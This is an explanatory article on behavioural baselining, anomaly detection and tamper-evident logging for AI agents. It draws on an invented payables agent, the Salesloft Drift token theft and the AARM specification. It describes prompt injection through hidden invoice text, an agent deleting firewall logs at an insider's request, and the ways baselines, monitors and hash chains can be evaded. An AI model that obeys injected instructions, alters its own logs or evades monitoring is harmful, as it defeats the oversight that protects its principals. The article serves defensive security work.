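# Baselines of normal behaviour for AI agents, and the extra checks that anomalies trigger

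## Execution context, baseline, anomaly and step-up check

Behavioural baselining is a security practice in which an organisation records what a user or program does, works out what is normal, and looks more closely at any departure from it. Researchers developed it in the 1980s and 1990s for human users and ordinary programs. Organisations now apply it to AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The response to a departure may be only an alert to a security team, or it may also hold up the action. Step-up verification requires stronger or fresher proof before a particular action goes ahead, and a review gate holds the action until a person or a separate system approves it.

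### Agents and the circumstances in which they act

An agent's output, unlike a plain chatbot's, causes other software to run. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. The model acts by issuing tool calls. A tool call is a request that names one tool and supplies its arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a supplier number or an amount. A session is the series of tool calls in one continuous stretch of work, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

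Consider an invented accounts-payable agent. Each weekday it reads invoices from one mailbox, looks up the supplier in the company's records and prepares payments under €5,000. Its action pattern (which tools it calls, in what order, how often and with what arguments) varies little from day to day. Nor does its execution context, the set of circumstances around each call:

| Part of the context | Normal for the payables agent | A departure |
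|---|---|---|
| Identity | its own service account | a second program using the same account |
| Principal | the finance department | a request on behalf of someone unknown to the company |
| Task | preparing supplier payments | exporting the supplier list |
| Network origin | the company's own servers | an address at an unfamiliar hosting firm |
| Time | weekdays | Sunday at 3 a.m. |
| Versions of model, instructions and tools | the versions the company last approved | a new model version, installed overnight |

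Logging standards already cover part of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft format for software logs from an open-source project, defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation and the instructions. The instructions field is opt-in, so a log can follow the format and still omit the instructions the model was given. An investigator would then see that the agent's behaviour changed, but not that somebody had rewritten the prompt the day before.

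An agent's identity is less settled than the table suggests. Booth and colleagues list two questions as open: which metadata the identity needs, and whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with each task. This matters for baselines because if an agent gets a new identity for every task and nothing links those identities, there is no history to compare its behaviour with.

### From record to response

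The practice has four stages: record, baseline, comparison and response. The company first writes every tool call the payables agent makes, with its context, to a tamper-evident record, which exposes any later change or deletion.

It builds the baseline from some weeks of that record. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two of the simplest methods. One lists the pairs seen during a learning period, such as this agent with this payee or this network, and flags any pair not on the list. The other tracks volumes and expresses each new count as a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. If the payables agent prepares an average of 20 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 3, a day with 41 payments has a z-score of (41 − 20) / 3 = 7. The paper also covers models of order, which flag an event that is unlikely to follow the one before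 it. The payables agent always looks up a supplier before it prepares a payment, so such a model would flag a payment with no lookup, even though the agent regularly uses both tools.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends building a separate baseline for each deployment from the mix of tools, the rate of calls, their arguments and their cost. Separate baselines make sense because 41 payments a day may be low for a larger firm.

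An anomaly is a departure from the baseline that exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations, a day with 30 or more payments is an anomaly for the payables agent; if it is five, the day needs at least 36. An anomaly need not be harmful, since the end of a quarter might well bring 32 genuine invoices. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected.

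The response to an anomaly can be mild or severe. *SoK* lists measures such as pausing the tools that change anything, switching the agent to a dry run, requiring a human decision and revoking the agent's short-lived credentials. When the payables agent prepares a first payment to a new payee, a proportionate response might be to hold that payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, while letting the rest of the day's invoices go through.

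Some products use fixed gates and no baseline. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a commercial agent much like the invented one: it watches a mailbox, identifies the vendor and drafts the purchase invoice. Any vendor record it creates starts out blocked, and staff must unblock it before invoicing can proceed. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, creating a vendor always needs human approval. The overview lists anomaly detection among the features the agent does not support. This design is defensible for a narrow job because a designer can name the dangerous steps in advance. Fixed gates protect less well against a danger nobody listed, such as a familiar vendor suddenly receiving four times the usual number of payments, unless the person reviewing the drafts notices.

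Unusual contexts and unusual actions call for different checks. If the payables agent's account makes its ordinary calls from an unknown network or on behalf of an unknown principal, it is unclear who is acting, and fresh proof of identity can settle that. If the agent is on its usual server at its usual hour but calls a tool it has never used or pays a new payee, the check needs to establish why. Proof of identity doesn't help with this, because the real agent can supply it even when following an attacker's instructions.

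### Origins in intrusion detection

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed building statistical profiles of users' behaviour from audit records and reporting departures from them. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), by Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, profiled programs instead. They logged more than 1.5 million system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the mail program sendmail as it handled 112 test messages, and stored which calls followed which within a short window. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 entries described all the normal behaviour. They then compared new traces with this record, using a window of 11. Successful break-ins through sendmail produced between 0.3% and 5.3% abnormal sequences, and two failed attacks produced 0.6% and 2.7%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced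 2.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch every break-in would also flag the mail loop. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account. Somayaji and Forrest's later *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* added an automatic response, delaying or aborting anomalous calls while the program was still running.

### Four causes of an anomaly

Forrest and colleagues expected stable patterns partly because the code of most programs does not change from run to run. An agent's model generates its actions anew each time, and they may differ even when the request is identical, so the agent's normal behaviour varies more. Departures from normal behaviour, which have at least four causes, add to this variation.

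Someone can copy the keys or tokens that prove an agent's identity and use them from elsewhere. The execution context usually changes, but the actions may look routine. A fixed rule can stop some of these attacks without a baseline. For example, if the payment system accepts the payables agent's token only from the company's own servers, a thief on another network can't use it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore overstates the case when it calls behavioural detection the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. Baselines matter more where nobody can write such a rule, or where the thief is already inside the network.

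In a prompt injection attack, an invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent's identity, network and hour of activity are all normal, and only the action reveals the attack. In the data from *AgentDrift*, a collection of synthetic agent runs, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) found that the instruction regularly comes in through a tool that reads, such as one that opens a web page or an email, and the damage is done through a tool that writes, sends or pays. Even this pattern may be hard to spot, because a compromised agent can keep producing plausible routine output (*Agent-Native Applications*, 2026).

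An anomaly can come from a malfunction, such as when a supplier lookup times out and the agent prepares the same payment twice. It can also come from gradual drift, where the agent's behaviour shifts over weeks because the invoices have changed or because the system learns from user feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing current inputs with a trusted reference set to detect drift. It also warns that an attacker can cause drift deliberately by poisoning the feedback.

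Any baseline that updates itself can miss slow change. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes how statistical baselines lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because the abnormal days become part of the average. If the number of payments the payables agent makes rises by one a week, a baseline built on the last 30 days may never raise an alert. Freezing the baseline fixes this but causes a stream of alerts after every genuine change in the business.

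An agent's behaviour can depart from its baseline for legitimate reasons, such as when the company takes on a supplier, adds a tool or installs a new model. Even a security improvement can look like a fault. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), a model fetched a verification code with its tools and completed a password change that the user had authorised. After training against prompt injection, it stopped halfway and asked the user for the code. A monitor whose baseline predates the training would detect an unfamiliar ending to a familiar task. *MCPShield* (2026), a defence that has a language model score changes in the behaviour of tool servers, addresses the problem in its prompt, which states that changes alone are not malicious and reserves high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

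Suppose the payables agent prepares a payment of €4,800 to an account it has never paid. The cause could be a thief with the agent's token, hidden text in an invoice, a misread account number, or a new supplier sending its first bill. The new payee looks the same in all four cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart: where the call came from, what the invoice said, whether anyone changed the model or its instructions that week, and whether purchasing has heard of the supplier. Much of that evidence isn't in the agent's pattern of actions, which is a good reason to record context along with actions.

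### Measuring a detector

Tests of anomaly detectors often use three measures. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. If a detector examines 100 harmful and 100 harmless sessions and flags 80 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless ones, its recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is 10% and its precision is 80 out of 90, or about 89%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision falls as harmful cases become rarer.

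AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Even with a high AUROC, an operator has to decide how high a score must be before the agent stops.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple statistical classifier that uses surface features on 12,536 synthetic runs, 5,536 of which contain successful injections. It found 55.4% of the injections overall, but recall varied widely by type of attack. It caught 88.0% of the runs in which the attacker's goal took over every remaining step, 8.2% of those in which the agent recovered after one or two hijacked steps, and 23.1% of those with a single hijacked step among normal ones. Payment fraud would probably look like the last two types,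 since one payment is enough. The published scores imply a precision of about 78%, but 44% of the runs are attacks, and precision would be lower at a company where attacks are a far smaller share.

The collection also contains 1,500 harmless runs written to look suspicious, with legitimate audit requests and money transfers. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B review the labels, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500, often because it thought the content should count as malicious. The model is well behind current ones and also wrongly rejected the labels on most of the real attacks, so the result is weak evidence about what a better reviewer would do. It does show that a reviewer can react to alarming words and overlook whether the action fits the task.

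### What six cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends monitoring agents as they run, with rules or behavioural baselines that trigger alerts or pauses. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with the US agencies NSA and CISA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026 and CISA (2026) on 1 May. It also recommends giving agents trust scores and lowering an agent's trust level after anomalous behaviour. Agents should present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, under the same guidance, which amounts to a standing step-up check.

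Two further recommendations protect the monitoring from the agent itself. The first is that agents should have no write access to logs, and a request to delete logs should wait for a human decision. In the agencies' example of what can otherwise happen, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. An agent that could edit its own record could also alter the baseline built from it. The second recommendation is that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent's choices through prompt injection would also control whether it asked for approval.

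One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the case of the payables agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every step. A baseline of identities and networks could easily miss this attack, while one that covered payees, amounts and contract changes would have a better chance of detecting it.

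The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners does not specify how large a departure from the baseline should pause an agent, how long a history a baseline needs, or how many false alarms are tolerable. The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) found that current frameworks for deploying agents did not keep behavioural baselines from one session to the next. The agencies' fallback is to confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it is hard to count preparing payments, even small ones, as such a task.

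## The Salesloft Drift break-in: an agent's tokens used from unfamiliar places

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from the Salesforce systems of companies that had installed it. Drift, made by the sales-software company Salesloft, answers visitors on its customers' websites. Salesforce is a widely used online system for customer records and support requests. The attackers used the same method as the token thief in the payables example.

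Drift reached Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to another without handing over a password. Once the user approves the connection, the program receives an access token, a string of characters it sends with each request, and usually a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Nobody has to log in again, which suits an agent that works around the clock.

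### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The break-in began months before the thefts. According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on the code-hosting service GitHub from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around. They then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' tokens. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that September, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment.

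Google's threat intelligence group published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August. It reports that the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers exported support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities, then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

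Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that it disabled the Drift connection on 27 August and all other Salesloft connections on 28 August. Google advised customers the same day to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took the agent offline from 5 to 16 September.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). CyberScoop describes the 700 as targets and includes Okta, an identity-software company where the attempts failed, so the figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. By then, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the campaign had reached them, and more than 20 of those sold security products.

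### Five days inside Cloudflare's Salesforce

The most precise timeline comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website. At 22:14:08 UTC on 12 August, the attackers used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from an AWS address. One second later, they requested a list of every type of record it held. The next evening, they read the structure of the support-case records and ran a broad query on them. The query returned one of the larger responses in the early days of the break-in, so the attackers had probably taken some customer data by then.

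On 14 August the attackers counted the accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's limits on requests from other programs. After about two quiet days they returned to count the cases. On Sunday 17 August they logged in at 11:11:23 from a new IP address at the hosting company DigitalOcean, and 33 seconds later they started a bulk export. It ran for three minutes and 22 seconds and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

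The attackers deleted the job, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues likewise found that the attackers had deleted query jobs without affecting the logs. Cloudflare used the logs to reconstruct the attack and established that the attackers had taken the text of cases but no attachments. It then searched that text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to Cloudflare's services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare could not tell from the logs how the attackers had obtained Drift's credential, because that theft happened at Salesloft.

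Cloudflare began its response only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. By then the export was six days old.

### Why the tokens passed

The stolen tokens were genuine, customers had approved the connection, and the queries stayed within the permissions those customers had granted. A person logging in may also have to enter a code from a phone, but an agent making routine background requests normally presents only its token. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that nothing requires software companies to tie tokens to something that would prevent their reuse.

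Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which reviews this and similar campaigns, describes the activity as often indistinguishable from legitimate use. In the Drift break-in, the identity and permissions matched legitimate use, but the connections came from unfamiliar addresses. Salesloft told its partners that all of Drift's traffic should come from a documented set of addresses, and that they should investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. A customer with that list and a record of logins could have spotted the intruder without examining any queries.

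### Which parts of the context were unusual

Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses that the attackers had used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two were at AWS and DigitalOcean. All the activity in Cloudflare's timeline came from the AWS and DigitalOcean addresses, so an alert for Tor traffic alone would have missed it. Drift also ran on AWS, so a baseline that recorded only the hosting company, and not Drift's exact addresses, might have accepted the attackers' AWS address.

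Another clue was the user agent, a line of text that programs usually send to identify themselves when they call Salesforce. The four published examples from the break-in include two common Python libraries and "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". If Drift's own servers never sent these names, their appearance was an anomaly. User agents are weaker evidence than addresses because the sender writes the text, so an attacker can copy Drift's.

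The queries look odd for a website chat agent. It has little obvious reason to count every account or export every support case, and even less to search cases for known patterns of secrets, as one of the sample queries Salesloft released does. But the published reports list the attackers' queries without a profile of Drift's normal ones, so outsiders can't measure how unusual the attackers' queries were.

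The timing of the activity probably did not help expose the break-in. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in Salesforce logs, describes accounts used by connected software as steadily active, day and night. A Sunday export that would look strange from the payables agent could therefore be normal for Drift.

At Cloudflare, the signals would have appeared in this order:

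| Signal | When it appeared | What a customer needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Address outside Drift's documented set | 12 August, at the first login | login records and Salesloft's list |
| Request for every type of record | 12 August, one second later | detailed request logs and a history of Drift's requests |
| Counts of accounts, contacts and users | 14 August, just after midnight | the same |
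| A second unfamiliar address | 17 August, 33 seconds before the export | login records and Salesloft's list |
| Unusual volume of data | 17 August, during the export | detailed logs and a history of Drift's volumes |

An alert on the first address would have warned Cloudflare about four and a half days before the bulk export, but less than a day before the broad query on 13 August. An alert on volume could hardly have stopped the export, which took three minutes. But it could have shortened the six days between the export and Cloudflare learning of it, during which the thieves could have tried any secrets they found.

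This reconstruction uses indicators that investigators compiled after they knew which activity was malicious, and one incident is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate. If Drift often changed servers or ran large exports itself, the same alerts would also have fired on days with no attack.

### How an address restriction stopped the attempt at Okta

Okta used Drift too, and the attackers had a token for its Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers' attempts failed because they came from an unauthorised network address. CyberScoop adds that Okta found a "short burst of attempts" from outside an address range it had configured by hand. Bradbury hypothesises that a single script tried all the targets at once. That doesn't fit well with the slow exploration at Cloudflare, unless the script only tested tokens and the attackers later returned to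 the systems where the tokens worked.

The restriction was a fixed rule. Okta's administrators listed the addresses from which Drift could connect, and Salesforce refused connections from any others. The rule needed no history of Drift's behaviour, so it would have worked on the agent's first day. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) explains that the vendor has to declare its addresses, as Drift's vendor had, and the receiving system has to support the restriction, as Salesforce does. Okta says many online services don't offer it. Where it is available, Bradbury describes days or weeks of testing. Somebody must also update the list whenever the vendor moves its servers, or the agent will stop working.

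Okta sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in this story. But Zscaler, a security company that lost customer data in the same campaign, drew a similar lesson about limiting addresses.

The rule blocked the attackers, but Okta discovered their attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the compromise. An alert on refused connections might have revealed the theft of the token sooner. Such a rule also protects only the systems where someone has set it up. Elastic, a search-software company, found its Salesforce environment untouched but one email account exposed through Drift's email integration.

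An address restriction would not have helped if the attackers had sent their queries from Drift's own servers. This was a realistic danger because they had already been inside Drift's AWS environment. Okta also recommends binding each token cryptographically to the program that received it, so that a copy fails on another machine, but this gives little protection against someone who controls the original program. The address and the token would then both look right, and only the queries or the volume of data could reveal the theft.

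### What a learned baseline would have needed

A learned baseline could have covered those queries and volumes. Salesforce's guide recommends flagging an account when it uses a new address or new client software, accesses a new type of record, or has an unusually large daily total. According to the guide, anomaly detection works best where behaviour is consistent, as it may well be for an agent that does one job for one website. Okta makes the same point about connected software, which has stable network locations.

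Such a baseline needs weeks of detailed logs from before the attack, and a response fast enough to make a difference. Salesforce warns that some of its built-in anomaly alerts, including the one for unusual requests by programs, can take hours and do not block anything. It recommends policies with fixed rules for blocking in real time. An alert that took hours would still have been useful on 12 August. Microsoft has since added alerts for connected apps that use a new address, type of record or endpoint (a specific address within Salesforce's programming interface).

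Zscaler's case should have been the easiest to detect. The company had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. After that, Drift's normal activity should have been close to zero, so almost any request was an anomaly. Zscaler's first alert came from Salesforce a week after the theft ended. Revoking the token in July would have prevented the theft without any monitoring.

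### Which customers had the records

Many customers may have lacked the logs needed to build a baseline. According to Salesforce's *Access and Use Your Event Log Files*, the standard licence currently provides daily files of logins, with network addresses, and total counts of requests from programs, and keeps them for 24 hours. A paid add-on covers more than 50 types of event and can keep files for up to a year. Salesforce explained in an August 2025 investigation guide that only its real-time event stream shows which records a program queried, and that some organisations don't realise they have to configure it.

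If the standard terms were the same in August 2025, a customer without the add-on would have had to check the login file within a day to see the strange address. By 20 August, when Salesloft revoked the tokens, the file for 12 August would have been gone. Such customers could still reconstruct part of an attack, because Salesforce lets them request certain logs from the previous 30 days. But they could not have built a baseline of Drift's queries, because the daily totals would have been deleted after 24 hours. The published accounts don't show how many of the 700 organisations had the add-on.

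### The same theft through other software

Later thefts followed a similar course. In autumn 2025 attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a customer-management product, and Okta reports that its controls protected it again. In June 2026 attackers targeted Klue, a market-intelligence platform. According to Datadog Security Labs, the user agents suggested Python scripts, as several had in the Drift campaign. Klue warned all its customers on 13 June without telling them which were affected. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* reports that staff at the security company Huntress received extortion emails three days later. These repeats make new addresses and client software more credible as warning signs, but they don't show how often harmless changes would set off the same alerts.

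In the Drift campaign, the attackers used the agent's credentials to query Salesforce directly, without needing to control the agent's model. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs. Drift's own record of its conversations and tool calls would not have contained those queries, so a baseline built only on that record would have missed the theft.

The incident is therefore no evidence of how well monitoring detects prompt injection. Salesforce was tightening its defences against prompt injection that same month by requiring human confirmation before its own agents took actions such as creating a support case or resetting a password. Such a step in Drift's agent could not have stopped the thieves, because they never went through the agent.

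## AARM: a record of actions from which a baseline can be built

The logs that exposed the Salesloft thieves belonged to Salesforce, and its customers had little say in what those logs contained. A company that runs its own agent can decide what to record, where to record it, and how to make later changes to the record visible. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that does this. AARM software sits between an agent and its tools, evaluates each action before it runs, and writes a signed record of the action and the decision. Errico mentions baselines only in passing, but these records contain much of the data needed to build one.

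The specification dates from February 2026. In April the software company Vanta gave it to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, as Errico (2026) announced in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*. The Alliance invites members to help shape conformance requirements and benchmarks on its page *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI agents, announced on 3 August that its product conforms to the specification.

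A conforming product has the required functions, but conformance doesn't measure how many attacks the product stops or how many harmless actions it blocks. The specification includes no measured results on either. For speed, Errico gives only estimates: under a millisecond to match a fixed rule, and perhaps tens to hundreds of milliseconds to calculate how far an action has strayed from the user's request.

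### How AARM judges an action

AARM treats the model and the software around it as possibly compromised, because both process text that an attacker may have written. When the agent issues a tool call, a mediator intercepts it. A context accumulator supplies the session history, and a policy engine checks the call and that history against the company's rules. Separate workflows handle calls that must wait for approval or more information. A receipt generator then records what happened. The design depends on all these components being trustworthy, so it fails if an attacker controls them.

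Each action has six parts: the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identity behind it, the session context and the time. Identity has four layers, which for the payables agent would be the member of the finance department it works for, its service account, the particular agent and session, and the permissions all of these held at that moment. If a second program used the same service account, the agent and session layer could distinguish the two.

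After each action, the accumulator updates the context with the action, its output, and signals derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data the agent has just read. The context covers only one session. A session in which the payables agent prepares 41 payments may look consistent throughout, and only a comparison with earlier days shows that 41 is unusual. A company could supply that comparison as an anomaly score, which AARM's rules may use along with their other inputs.

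Errico sorts actions into four classes by how much the context matters:

- A forbidden action never runs. Errico's example is deleting a production database, and for the payables agent it might be switching off the payment limit. No explanation in the session can change the result.
- A context-dependent deny applies to an action that policy normally allows. The payables agent may read the supplier list and may email suppliers, but emailing an outside address just after reading the whole list looks like theft.
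- A context-dependent allow applies to an action that policy normally blocks. If a clerk has asked the agent to cancel a duplicate payment, the request can justify a cancellation that would otherwise fail.
- A context-dependent defer applies when the evidence is missing or contradictory. An invoice might give a new bank account while the supplier lookup has timed out.

The policy engine must be able to return five decisions: allow the action, deny it, modify its parameters, defer it, or step it up. Modification might remove an outside address from an email's copy line before sending it to the other recipients. Deferral suspends the action until more information arrives. AARM's "step-up" pauses the action until a human approves it, but does not require fresh proof of identity.

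Each rule has a condition, a decision and a priority. One of Errico's example rules denies an email to an outside address if the agent has read personal data earlier in the session. If two rules of equal priority conflict, the system must defer the action. Any action that depends on the deferred action's output has to wait too. If a deferred action runs out of time, the system denies it by default. The system also limits how many actions can wait at once, and denies new ones once that limit is reached. These limits prevent a forgotten request from being allowed by default, but a badly written rule can then stop a working agent.

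### Where to install the recorder

Errico describes four places to intercept actions. Each leaves different gaps in the record:

| Location | What it records well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | calls that pass through it, with their arguments | direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands; the user's request, unless other software passes it on |
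| Code inside the agent's software | calls, the user's request, the conversation and memory | tools reached through code that nobody connected to the recorder |
| Operating system kernel | programs, files and network connections | the purpose of an action and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Hook inside a vendor's service | whatever the vendor exposes | actions on paths the hook does not cover, and context the vendor withholds |

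For the payables agent, a gateway is a sensible starting point if all its tools use the same protocol. The company then needs to block other network routes, or the agent could reach the payment system without the gateway recording it. Code inside the agent gives a more detailed record, but it depends on software that an attacker may have compromised.

A kernel recorder cannot support AARM's context-dependent decisions on its own, but it is harder to bypass and can capture actions missing from the agent's own log. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) show this in *AgentSpy*, which describes a tool that records at the level of the operating system. When an agent runs a helper script that reads private keys and uploads them, the agent's log contains one command, while AgentSpy captures the files the script opened and the hosts it contacted. The researchers found no significant increase in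 running time from this monitoring.

A recorder in any of these places would have missed the Drift thieves, who bypassed the agent. Errico suggests that customers who don't control an agent enforce AARM at the tools they do control. In the Drift case, that would have meant relying on Salesforce again.

### What the receipt contains

AARM calls its record of an action a receipt. The receipt must include the tool, operation, parameters and time; the session and its context; all four identity layers; and the decision, with the rule and reason behind it. It also records any approval or deferral and the outcome, and carries a digital signature that anyone with the public key can check offline.

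The required fields omit two parts of the execution context that a baseline needs, the network origin of a call and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. A company can add them, and other designs already include some. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype whose entries identify the agent's program, its tool wrappers and the policy in force by version or hash. The entries also record whether an action ran in development or production, and separate the action the model proposed from the one that ran, which would help if a gateway had changed a payment before sending it.

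Structured fields also make the record easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search for security-rule evaluations returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search on the dedicated field returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but a program learning what is normal still needs structured fields to distinguish an amount from an account number.

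### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A signature on each receipt reveals changes to that receipt but not the deletion of a whole receipt, because the remaining receipts still verify. A hash chain also reveals deletions, because each entry depends on the one before it.

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns a record of any length into a short value. The same record always gives the same value, while changing one character gives an unrelated one. The method assumes that nobody can find two records with the same hash. Each entry in the chain stores

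h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here are four entries from the payables agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column shows what a checker calculates after someone changes the account in record 3 from 9902 to 4471 to hide a fraudulent payment:

| i | Original record | Stored h(i) | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, read invoice 7731 | a41c | a41c |
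| 2 | 09:01, look up supplier 118 | 07be | 07be |
| 3 | 09:02, prepare €4,800 to account 9902 | d35f | 62a8 |
| 4 | 09:04, read invoice 7732 | 19c0 | f17d |

The checker hashes 07be with the altered record and gets 62a8, which does not match the stored d35f. If the editor replaces d35f with 62a8, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because 19c0 was the hash of record 4 together with d35f. Deleting record 3 also causes a mismatch at entry 4. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every hash from entry 3 to the end.

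A computer can do that quickly, and the rewritten chain will pass verification. The end of the chain is especially weak because nothing follows the last entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the final event.

AARM requires the signatures but only recommends a hash chain for the session context. Errico lists chained storage of the receipts themselves as a direction for research. A product could therefore meet the core requirements and still let someone delete a receipt unnoticed, so a buyer should ask about deletion separately.

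### Merkle trees and the 20 hashes

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, because the auditor needs every entry between it and the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four payables records, the logger hashes each record to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a with b to get the left branch, c with d to get the right branch, and the two branches together to get the root.

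To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record, d and the left branch. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get the right branch, and combines the two branches. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, record 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

The proof needed two hashes for four records. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million is about 2²⁰, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes each, which makes the proof about 640 bytes.

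In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a version of this tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. An agent making several hundred tool calls a minute produces fewer than 17 a second, so even this early prototype could have served about a hundred such agents.

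Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees at a much larger scale. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can audit these logs and look for suspicious certificates. According to the IETF's 2021 draft of the same document, someone who holds a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log includes it, and failure to provide that proof is evidence that the log is at fault.

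### Outside witnesses

Neither structure protects a log from tampering by its owner unless someone else holds an earlier hash. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, makes the latest hash available so that operators can copy it to locked storage or a transparency log.

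Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that sends a hash to a public blockchain after every 100 events. They tested it against forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so the log's own chain and tree detected none of the ten forks, but the hashes on the blockchain exposed all of them. Using measured transaction sizes and assumed fees, they estimated a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network.

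AARM also says that hash chains on storage that cannot be overwritten are enough for internal audits, without a blockchain. The payables agent's company could send each evening's final hash to its external auditor. An intruder who took over the log at 4 p.m. could still rewrite that day's entries, so a company worried about this should send the hash more often. However often it does so, the intruder could still write false entries after the takeover.

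### False entries, missing entries and bad behaviour

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that calls the model and runs the tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes false entries. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the chain's check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

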